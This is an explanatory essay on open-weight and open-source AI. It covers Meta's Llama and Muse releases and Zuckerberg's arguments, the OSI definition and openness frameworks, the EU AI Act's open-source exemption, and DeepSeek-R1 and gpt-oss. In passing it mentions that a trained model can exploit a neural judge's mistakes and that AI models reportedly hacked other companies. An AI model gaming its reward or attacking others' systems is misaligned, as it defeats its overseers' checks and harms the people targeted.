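Meta disclosed more about the training data for the leaked model than for its successors. The 2023 paper on LLaMA listed each source and its share of the training text, including 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from books. The company Together used this description to build a public imitation of the dataset. For Llama 2, Meta said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available sources, without data from its own products. It also did not release the more than one million human judgements it had collected to teach the model which answers people prefer.

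The list of sources had made Meta easier to sue. It named Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, and a group of authors cited the list when they sued Meta on 7 July 2023, eleven days before Llama 2 came out. Eleven days is too short for the lawsuit alone to explain the vaguer description, but Meta could have foreseen the legal risk before then.

Meta remained far more open about its methods than OpenAI had been with GPT-4. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 gives the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the rough mix of subjects in the training text. It also records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, most of them due to hardware, which is useful to anyone planning a run on thousands of processors. But it doesn't identify the texts, so a researcher who finds that Llama answers a test correctly can't search the training data to check whether the answers were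 in it.

### Zuckerberg's case for open source AI

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, together with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and could compete with the best closed models. He compared AI to operating systems, where open source Linux had eventually displaced the closed versions of Unix that large companies sold in the early days of high-performance computing. He expected AI to develop the same way and predicted that Llama would be the most advanced model in the industry from 2025.

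Part of the letter explained why releasing Llama was good for Meta. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple's rules had constrained what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI as well. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* treated Apple's restrictions as central to his motives. If many companies used Llama, they would write tools and design chips for it, and Meta would benefit. He thought releasing a model gave away little, because rivals would soon have something similar. Meta, unlike OpenAI, didn't make its money by selling access to models.

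That last argument is about complements, which are products that people use together. A company that sells advertising beside AI-assisted services gains when AI gets cheaper, just as a carmaker gains from cheap petrol. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Meta also differed in having no cloud-computing business through which to offer its models. Releasing the weights let Amazon and Google host Llama on their cloud services.

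On safety, Zuckerberg distinguished accidental from deliberate harm. He argued that openness reduces accidents because many outsiders can examine a model. For deliberate harm, he proposed comparing a model with what a criminal could already find through a search engine, which is an argument from marginal risk. He thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold small-scale criminals in check. He added that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

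The first safety claim is weaker for AI than for Linux, because outsiders can't inspect weights line by line as they can source code. The claim about computing power is plausible for spam or hacking, where defenders can use the same model to filter messages and find bugs. It is less plausible for biological weapons, since a government with a thousand times as many processors still needs months to test and manufacture a vaccine. Bostrom raised a similar doubt in 2016.

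Zuckerberg's third group of claims concerned shared benefit. He called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) because it would give more people access to AI and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. He estimated that developers could run the largest Llama on their own hardware for about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o. What developers did with the models supports this part of the letter well. They could fine-tune Llama on confidential records without sending those records to another company, and no supplier could withdraw the model or raise its price. However, two months after the letter, European developers learned that Meta could still decide who would get the next model.

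### The charge of open-washing

Smith and colleagues describe "open-washing" as marketing a system as open in order to influence regulators, policymakers and consumers, while withholding what people need to scrutinise or reuse it. Critics of Llama made two complaints that fit this description, one about the restrictions in its licence and one about the missing training data. The Open Source Initiative objected to the licence restrictions the month Llama 2 came out.

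In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative adopted its Open Source AI Definition, which Llama does not meet. Meta replied that there was no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions did not cover the complexities of modern models. It defended its use policy as a protection against harm.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about data, because there is no agreement on what the "source" of a model is, but it doesn't address the complaint about the licence. A clause that excludes companies with 700 million users means the same thing for a language model as for any other software, and the rule against such clauses is much older than Llama. Meta could have avoided the dispute by calling its models "open-weight". But "open source" is more flattering, and it also had practical value because the European Union's AI Act exempts some open source models from some duties.

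Smith and colleagues also warn that selective openness can help a dominant company set technical standards and profit from other people's work without giving up control. Meta gained in this way, but Zuckerberg had said openly in his letter that he wanted an industry built around Llama. The outsiders who improved Llama benefited too, because they got a model that had been very expensive to train, though only Meta could decide what came next.

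### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter about AI that surpasses human abilities. He still wanted to share the benefits of such AI as broadly as possible, but he expected new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

He gave investors another reason the same day. Some models were becoming too large for most people to run, he said, and Meta was considering whether releasing those would mainly help competitors. He denied that his thinking had changed much and pointed out that Meta had never released everything. He had indeed told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models if their capabilities changed in a way that made releasing them irresponsible. His concern about competitors was harder to reconcile with the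 2024 letter, which had said that releasing a model gave them no great advantage.

Meta was also rebuilding its AI division. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring, so Zuckerberg's prediction that Llama would lead the industry in 2025 had failed. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

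The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. According to crypto.news, Meta offered the API only to invited partners, and Wang said there were plans to open-source future versions. *Life After Llama* reported that Muse Spark led on some medical and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out tasks by itself.

Meta returned to releasing weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no limit on users or purposes. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Yet The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* pointed out that users don't get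 everything that went into the model. One missing part is the larger model Muse Spark. Verdict reported that the first phase of Glimmer's training used Muse Spark's logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. Logits contain much more information than the finished text, and an outsider can't obtain them in full without the larger model's weights.

Meta promised to release those too, for version 1.2, and did so on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. By then it had launched version 1.3, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would release that model's weights. Meta had also launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it is keeping proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Wang gave security and performance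 as reasons for this.

| Model | Announced (2026) | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Muse Spark** | April | Closed | None |
| **Muse Glimmer** | August | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| **Muse Spark 1.3** | September | Undecided at launch | None at launch |
| **Muse Wonder** | By October | Closed | None |
| **Muse Spark Open (version 1.2)** | October | Public | Meta's own, with commercial limits |

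Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta advertised in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so they fit, but few households own such machines. The new licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others can't. In the announcement, Meta accurately called the model open-weight and did not call it open source.

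Meta gave this version additional safety training because people can download it. That may explain some of the delay since April. But PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) advertised tools for fine-tuning the model from the day of its release, and fine-tuning can undo safety training.

### How the 2024 argument has aged

Alongside Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he wrote that Meta still strongly supported open source and would release "some open source models soon". PPC Land, a trade site for advertisers, remarked on how vague "some" and "soon" were. It also reported that Meta had signed an industry letter on open-weight models in July.

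Zuckerberg has in effect withdrawn his 2024 business argument that releasing a model gave away no great advantage because rivals would soon catch up. In 2026 he still thought that rivals copied innovations within months, but he concluded that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable". Meta's releases fit the later view. It opened Muse Spark 1.2 after launching two newer models, much as xAI released Grok 2.5 when it was already selling Grok 4.

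The claim that Meta doesn't sell access to models has also weakened. Meta now has an API for developers, and Zuckerberg plans to auction computing power to users who want more than the free service offers. Advertising still pays for most of this. For the second quarter of 2026, PPC Land put Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion, capital spending at $31.08 billion and free cash flow at only $784 million. With so little cash left over, Meta has a stronger reason to charge for its best model than it had in 2024, though it can still afford to give weights away more easily than a start-up with no other income. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, noted that some developers of open-weight models struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a free product.

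The hope of building an industry around Llama depended on Llama being the best downloadable model, which it no longer was by 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", but wrote that it was competing with Chinese models released months earlier. Openness still helps Meta stand out among American companies, which is how Ars Technica interpreted the August announcements in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but it is less likely to make Meta's models the standard.

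Meta's view of distillation has also changed. Zuckerberg now defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which Meta denied to its own users in Llama 2's licence. Meta's having fallen behind explains at most part of this change. A trailing company has more to learn from others' models, but Meta dropped its ban in July 2024, when Llama was at its strongest.

Zuckerberg kept the core of his safety argument, telling Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others raised. His example was a superintelligent lawyer, which would make the courts unfair if only one person had one but fairer if everyone did. In his revised argument, defenders would have more computing power and in some cases "more advanced models as well", and governments would receive unfinished versions of new models so that they could repair critical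 systems before the public got access. These changes support releasing weights after a delay more than releasing the best model immediately.

On biological weapons, he noted that criminals had rarely made harmful compounds although they had been able to for decades, and proposed adjusting the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That plan would work for a hosted model, but with downloadable weights the adjustment would come too late for the model that had caused the harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, objected more broadly. He told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why anyone thought they could control something far more capable.

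Meta has given its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This procedure is more definite than OpenAI's stated aim of open-sourcing its technology "when applicable". But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and can replace the directors, so the board's independence depends partly on his restraint.

The claim about shared benefit has changed the most. In 2024 Zuckerberg offered developers a model they could keep, and in 2026 he mainly promised billions of people a free assistant on Meta's servers. The assistant will probably reach many more people than Llama's weights did, but like any hosted service it gives them less independence. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open source AI is important, but he told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone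 used systems Meta designed, even fully open source ones. He hoped for as much competition as possible.

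## The Open Source AI Definition and the European Union's exemption

"Open source" had no formal definition for AI until October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, adopted version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It requires developers to release a model's weights and training code, but lets them describe some of the training data without releasing it. The European Union had already passed its AI Act, which sets its own conditions for what counts as open source and exempts some open source models from some duties.

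### What the definition requires

The software definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody could say clearly what that form was for an AI system, so the organisation had volunteer groups consider which parts of a system people need in order to change it. The groups concluded that the code for training and for processing data mattered more than access to the data. Volunteers then tested the definition on existing models.

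The definition adapts the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms. Anyone may use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The Open Source Initiative requires developers to supply three things that people need to exercise these freedoms:

- **Data information.** A skilled person must be able to build a substantially equivalent system from the developer's description of the training data. The description covers where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also lists where others can find the public data and where they can get the rest of what is obtainable, even if they have to pay.
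- **Code.** The developer must release the complete code for processing the data, training the system and running it, under an approved open source licence.
- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights under approved terms. The definition refers to "terms" because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, and so whether they need a licence.

A developer who releases only weights and calls them open source has to meet the same requirements. The models that passed the volunteers' tests included Pythia, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, failed. The volunteers thought a few others, including BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, would probably pass if their developers changed the licences.

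The Open Source Initiative reviews legal terms, as it does for software, but does not certify models. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*, a favourable assessment by a European think tank, points out that someone will have to check individual AI systems as well as their licences. Checking an AI system is much harder than checking software. A lawyer can read a licence in an afternoon, but the only conclusive way to find out whether a description of the data is detailed enough is to train a second model from it.

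### Why a description can be enough

The Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes according to what the law allows people to do with it. Anyone can freely copy and share open data, and anyone can inspect public data for as long as it stays online. People can acquire obtainable data from a third party, possibly for a fee. Unshareable data, such as medical records, can't lawfully be passed on, so the developer has to describe it in detail instead.

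Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' X-rays. It can't publish the images, but it can publish the weights, the code, and a description of how it chose and labelled the images. A second hospital could then assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' X-rays and train its own version of the model.

The Open Source Initiative's answers about the definition differ slightly from the definition on open data. The answers say that developers must share open data, and they list all legally shareable data among the things needed to modify a system. The definition requires only a list of the publicly available data and where to get it. The difference matters when a website disappears, because people trying to rebuild a model can no longer get the data from the listed source.

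The definition had support from people who build open models. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reported endorsements from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineers. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024), said the definition's data requirement went beyond what many supposedly open source models offered.

### The dispute over training data

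Critics who want all the data released argue that nobody can properly study or rebuild a model without it. As Smith and colleagues summarise this view, the training data serves as source code because a model's weights encode statistical patterns in it. If the hospital's model often misreads the X-rays of people over 80, a description of the training data might show that it included few such patients, but not that a radiologist had mislabelled a hundred of their images.

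The Open Source Initiative accepts that data is important for studying a model but says people don't necessarily use it to modify one. It points out that humans write the Linux kernel's source code and can reliably rebuild the program from it, whereas even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run. It also notes that the open source definition for software has never required full reproducibility.

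This answer works better for modifying models than for studying them. People who want to explain behaviour that a model picked up without anyone programming it need the training data more than people who want to modify the model, since there is no source code to read. The appeal to what people use in practice also supports a much weaker definition, which may require only the weights. A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open source network, records the objection that developers have made thousands of derivatives of Llama without its training code or data-processing code. The Open Source Initiative asks for more than weights because it wants outsiders to be able to modify a system on equal terms with its developers, but by that standard outsiders would need the data too.

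The legal argument for the compromise is stronger. All Things Open, an open source publication, points out that exceptions in European copyright law let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. A developer required to publish its dataset could therefore break the law even if it had trained its model legally. Works in the public domain in one country may be protected in another, and some Indigenous communities restrict who may share their knowledge. The Open Source Initiative fears that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, while developers of closed models could train on everything.

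Supporters of a full-data rule can reply that it would restrict the use of a label without banning any model. The hospital could still publish its weights and call them open-weight. The Free Software Foundation takes roughly this position. According to the OSPO Alliance's slides, the foundation would call an application trained on personal medical data nonfree, but thinks using it could be "ethically excusable". This approach keeps the term clear and lets the hospital do its work, although the hospital would lose any legal or financial advantage that depends on the label.

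Developers must disclose where their training data came from even when they can't share it, so the exception for unshareable data is narrower than it looks. This requirement addresses another worry, that the exception rewards developers for choosing such data. A company that had trained on pirated books would have to admit it, and few would want to after the lawsuit over Meta's use of Books3. The definition is therefore demanding even without requiring developers to release all their training data, and none of the leading commercial releases met it when the OSPO Alliance gave its presentation.

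The exception may help least in medicine, the field its supporters mention most often. Basdevant and colleagues warn that releasing weights doesn't necessarily protect privacy better than releasing data. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a hospital that isn't allowed to publish its records might not be able to publish the weights safely either.

The niche for fully open models isn't tiny, since two projects have produced useful general-purpose models. The Allen Institute trained OLMo on trillions of tokens of text that anyone can download. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its developers published the weights, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the dataset, which excludes websites whose owners had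 objected to AI training. OLMo and Apertus are weaker than the best open-weight models, but their developers had much less computing power than the leading companies, so the gap can't all be due to the data.

Neither project helps with medical records, where the disagreement is partly about values. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, said he did not yet know whether respecting users' rights required public training sets. He expected finding a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

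### Grading models instead

Some researchers prefer to measure how open a model is. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two questions that the word "open" often blurs.

 Completeness is how many of a model's parts the developer releases, and openness is whether each part has a licence that lets people use it freely. The framework lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes:

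- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- **Class I, Open Science:** everything in Class II, plus a detailed research paper, the training data, the code that processed it, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

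A release qualifies for a class only if it includes every component that class requires. White and colleagues grade only completeness. They treat licensing as pass or fail, so a model with a restrictive licence gets no class, however much its developer publishes. They also argue that weights are data and belong under open data licences, since it is legally untested whether a software licence such as Apache 2.0 protects people who modify and share the weights.

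The hospital's model could satisfy the Open Source AI Definition, but it could not rank above Class II in the framework unless the hospital released its X-rays. The framework's lowest class, Class III, is more lenient than the definition. Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, received Class III in January 2025 although its developer had not disclosed the training data. The framework calls such a release an "Open Model", but it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

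Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, developed an openness index that grades each component separately as open, partly open or closed. Lee and colleagues describe an early version with 13 components, including documentation of the architecture, a data sheet and the licence. A developer gets credit for each thing it releases, so a model doesn't lose its whole rating over one missing document. But if someone adds up the grades, a model with excellent documentation and secret data could get the same total as one with public data and poor documentation, though a researcher looking for biased training examples could use only the second. White and colleagues prefer classes to a calculated index because developers can see from each class what to release next.

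### Llama 3.1 and OLMo compared

The following table applies some of the framework's components to Llama 3.1 and OLMo.

| Component | First required in | Llama 3.1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture and final weights** | Class III | Public, under Meta's restrictive licence | Public, under an open licence |
| **Technical report and test results** | Class III | Public | Public |
| **Description of the data** | Class III | A rough mix of subjects | Detailed |
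| **Code for running the model** | Class II | Public, under Meta's restrictive licence | Public, under an open licence |
| **Training code** | Class II | Withheld | Public, under an open licence |
| **Training data** | Class I | Withheld | Public |
| **Data-processing code** | Class I | Withheld | Public |
| **Checkpoints from during training** | Class I | Withheld | Public |

Llama 3.1 fails the Open Source AI Definition for two separate reasons, its licence and its missing parts. If Meta had switched to a standard open source licence, start-ups could have used the model without Meta's conditions, but researchers would have learned nothing more about its training. Publishing the data under the old licence would have helped researchers but left start-ups bound by those conditions. The label "not open source" doesn't distinguish between these problems. It also puts Llama 2 in the same category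 as BLOOM, which the volunteers thought needed only new legal terms to qualify.

The checkpoints and data let researchers do experiments with OLMo that they can't do with Llama. For example, they can find the point in training at which OLMo learned a fact, and then search the text it had been trained on by then. Someone who only wants to summarise private documents at home doesn't need the checkpoints or data, and may reasonably choose the stronger model.

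### What the AI Act lifts

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23, would have qualified. The Act exempts developers of open source models from three duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

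| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep technical documentation for regulators** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Give documentation to companies that build on the model** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Have a policy for complying with copyright law** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
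| **Publish a summary of the training content** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model** | No | No | Yes |

The exemption leaves the duties on copyright and training content in place because an open licence reveals little about either, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. OLMo's developers must therefore publish a summary of their training content, as OpenAI must, even though OLMo's data is already public. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's idea of open source "minimalist" because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to replicate the model.

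The exemption's rationale, that public weights and information about a model's architecture and use already make it transparent, is only partly true. The documentation for regulators covers the training process, computing power and energy used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Nobody can determine these from the weights, so a regulator can test an exempt model thoroughly but may know less about its development than about a closed model's. This loss of information is tolerable for a modest model, and the reduced paperwork helps small teams most.

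### The Commission's conditions

The European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets the exemption in its July guidelines. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires another licence above a certain number of monthly users. The second restriction matches Llama's 700-million-user clause almost exactly. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has no such clause.

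The weights, the architecture and information about using the model must also be public. The developer has to explain what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and what others need to build it into a product, but doesn't have to release the training code. These requirements fall well short of the Open Source Initiative's test. Mistral's Mixtral meets the Commission's condition on licences because it was released under Apache 2.0, but it failed the volunteers' check because required components were missing.

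The Commission is also more tolerant of safety restrictions than the Open Source Initiative, which requires that use be allowed for any purpose. The Commission allows proportionate licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Its guidelines are not entirely consistent, since an earlier paragraph permits no restrictions on use except those that ensure credit and the sharing of derivatives on similar terms. A developer whose licence bans the design of weapons, for example, would have to rely on the later paragraph.

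The Commission is stricter about charging than the software movement, which lets developers charge for free software. A model loses the exemption if commercial users must pay for it, or if it is available only through the developer's own website and people have to pay or view advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data only for security. Developers may still sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model. Meta could therefore keep selling access to a stronger model without disqualifying Glimmer on that ground.

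Most people who fine-tune an open model do not take on a provider's duties. Those duties apply only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and even then people generally have to document only their own changes. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed limit would have put a heavier burden on people who adapt large models.

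### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier for GPT-3, the larger Apertus model took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1. That version would fall outside the exemption even if its licence were fully open source.

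Recital 104 explains that transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse a developer from its duties when a model could do harm on that scale. A developer can't recall released weights, so it makes sense to require the tests before release.

Some of the duties fit open-weight models poorly. Developers must protect a model against theft, which is pointless once anyone can download it, and must track serious incidents involving copies they can't see. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that monitoring is difficult. The code instead encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

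Computation is also a crude measure of danger, since a well-designed small model can be more capable than a large old one. Under the Act, a developer above the threshold can argue to the Commission that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Most academic projects fall below the threshold because reaching it is expensive. If a processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, before counting salaries and failed experiments. A non-profit that trained a model above the threshold would have the same duties as a commercial developer.

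### After the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The law did not change the open source exemption. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as of 27 July with amendments marked, and it shows none in the paragraph that lifts the documentation duties.

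Enforcement began on 2 August, and the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these discussions fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

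The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote that the office expected developers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative by then (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A foreign developer that relies on the open source exemption may have done neither. If the AI Office then decides that its licence doesn't qualify, the developer will have neglected all three duties that the exemption lifts. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means by a free and open-source licence.

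## DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's return to open weights

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open source licence without the terms that had disqualified Llama as open source. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek also explained how it had trained the model, which OpenAI had not done for its own reasoning models. Eleven days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, and in August OpenAI released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2.

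### How DeepSeek trained R1

Developers had usually taught models to reason by showing them solutions that people had written. In its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported that a model could learn to reason without them. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek started from a language model it already had and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program gave each attempt a reward for a correct answer in the required format, and the algorithm compared the attempts with each other:

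score = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn one point each, while the others earn nothing, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write attempts like the correct ones. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, all attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

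The model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It also started to write longer answers and go back over its reasoning, although DeepSeek had not taught it to do either.

The output of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward made the model slightly less accurate. Further training covered ordinary writing, helpfulness and safety.

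R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many to run on almost any personal computer, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, fine-tuning versions of Llama and of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples generated mostly with its own models. DeepSeek explicitly allowed others to distil R1, whereas OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models.

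### What DeepSeek disclosed and what it kept back

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the closest American equivalent. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and published charts showing that the model improved with more training and more time to think. It did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the data. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

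DeepSeek published the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the training stages, and described two approaches that had failed. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent about $30 using the method to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to check its own work on a number puzzle. This was a much smaller task than rebuilding R1, but it shows that outsiders could learn a working technique from the paper.

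DeepSeek did not release its training data or its full training code. The model-hosting company Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to recreate the missing parts. Such gaps are normal among open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. Unlike the reviewers of AlphaFold 3, its eight reviewers could download the model and test it. The new version gave more of the training settings, described the data by category and added a safety assessment. It also put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the base model, which DeepSeek estimated had cost about $5.6 million in computing.

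In January, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered that it had not deliberately trained on text from those models, though the web pages used to train its base model probably contained some. Nobody outside the company can check that answer without the training data.

### "On the wrong side of history"

R1's success frightened investors, and on 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Four days later, Altman and some colleagues answered questions on Reddit, where a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that the company was discussing this and wrote, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, he added that OpenAI needed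 a different open source strategy, that not all his colleagues agreed, and that this was not the company's highest priority.

Headlines left out these qualifications, which show that Altman was giving a personal opinion rather than announcing a change of policy. He also didn't say whether he regretted withholding weights, research or both. In the same session, he called R1 a very good model and predicted that OpenAI would have "less of a lead" than in earlier years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

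Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had called OpenAI's early openness a mistake because AI would become extremely powerful. Altman didn't dispute that argument. The obvious change since 2023 was that a competitor was now giving away a model nearly as good as OpenAI's.

### The release of gpt-oss

At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight language model in the coming months. In June, Altman postponed the release until later in the summer, saying his researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. OpenAI never made clear what that was. In July, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI later published a detailed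 account of its safety tests, which is good evidence for the July explanation.

OpenAI released two models on 5 August. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token, and the smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about four bits each, which let the larger model run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on a computer with 16 gigabytes. In 2020, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was too big for small organisations to run themselves, an argument that did not apply to gpt-oss.

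OpenAI released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, but *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) doesn't list the training data or training code among the released materials. The model card describes the data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It says only that OpenAI taught the models to reason with techniques similar to those used for o3, the company's strongest reasoning model that spring.

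| | o1 (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Withheld | Public, MIT licence | Public, Apache 2.0 licence |
| **The model's full reasoning** | Hidden from users | Visible | Visible |
| **Reinforcement learning method** | General terms | Algorithm, rewards and, later, settings | General terms |
| **Training data** | Withheld | Withheld, but later described by category | Withheld, with a brief description |
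| **Full training code** | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

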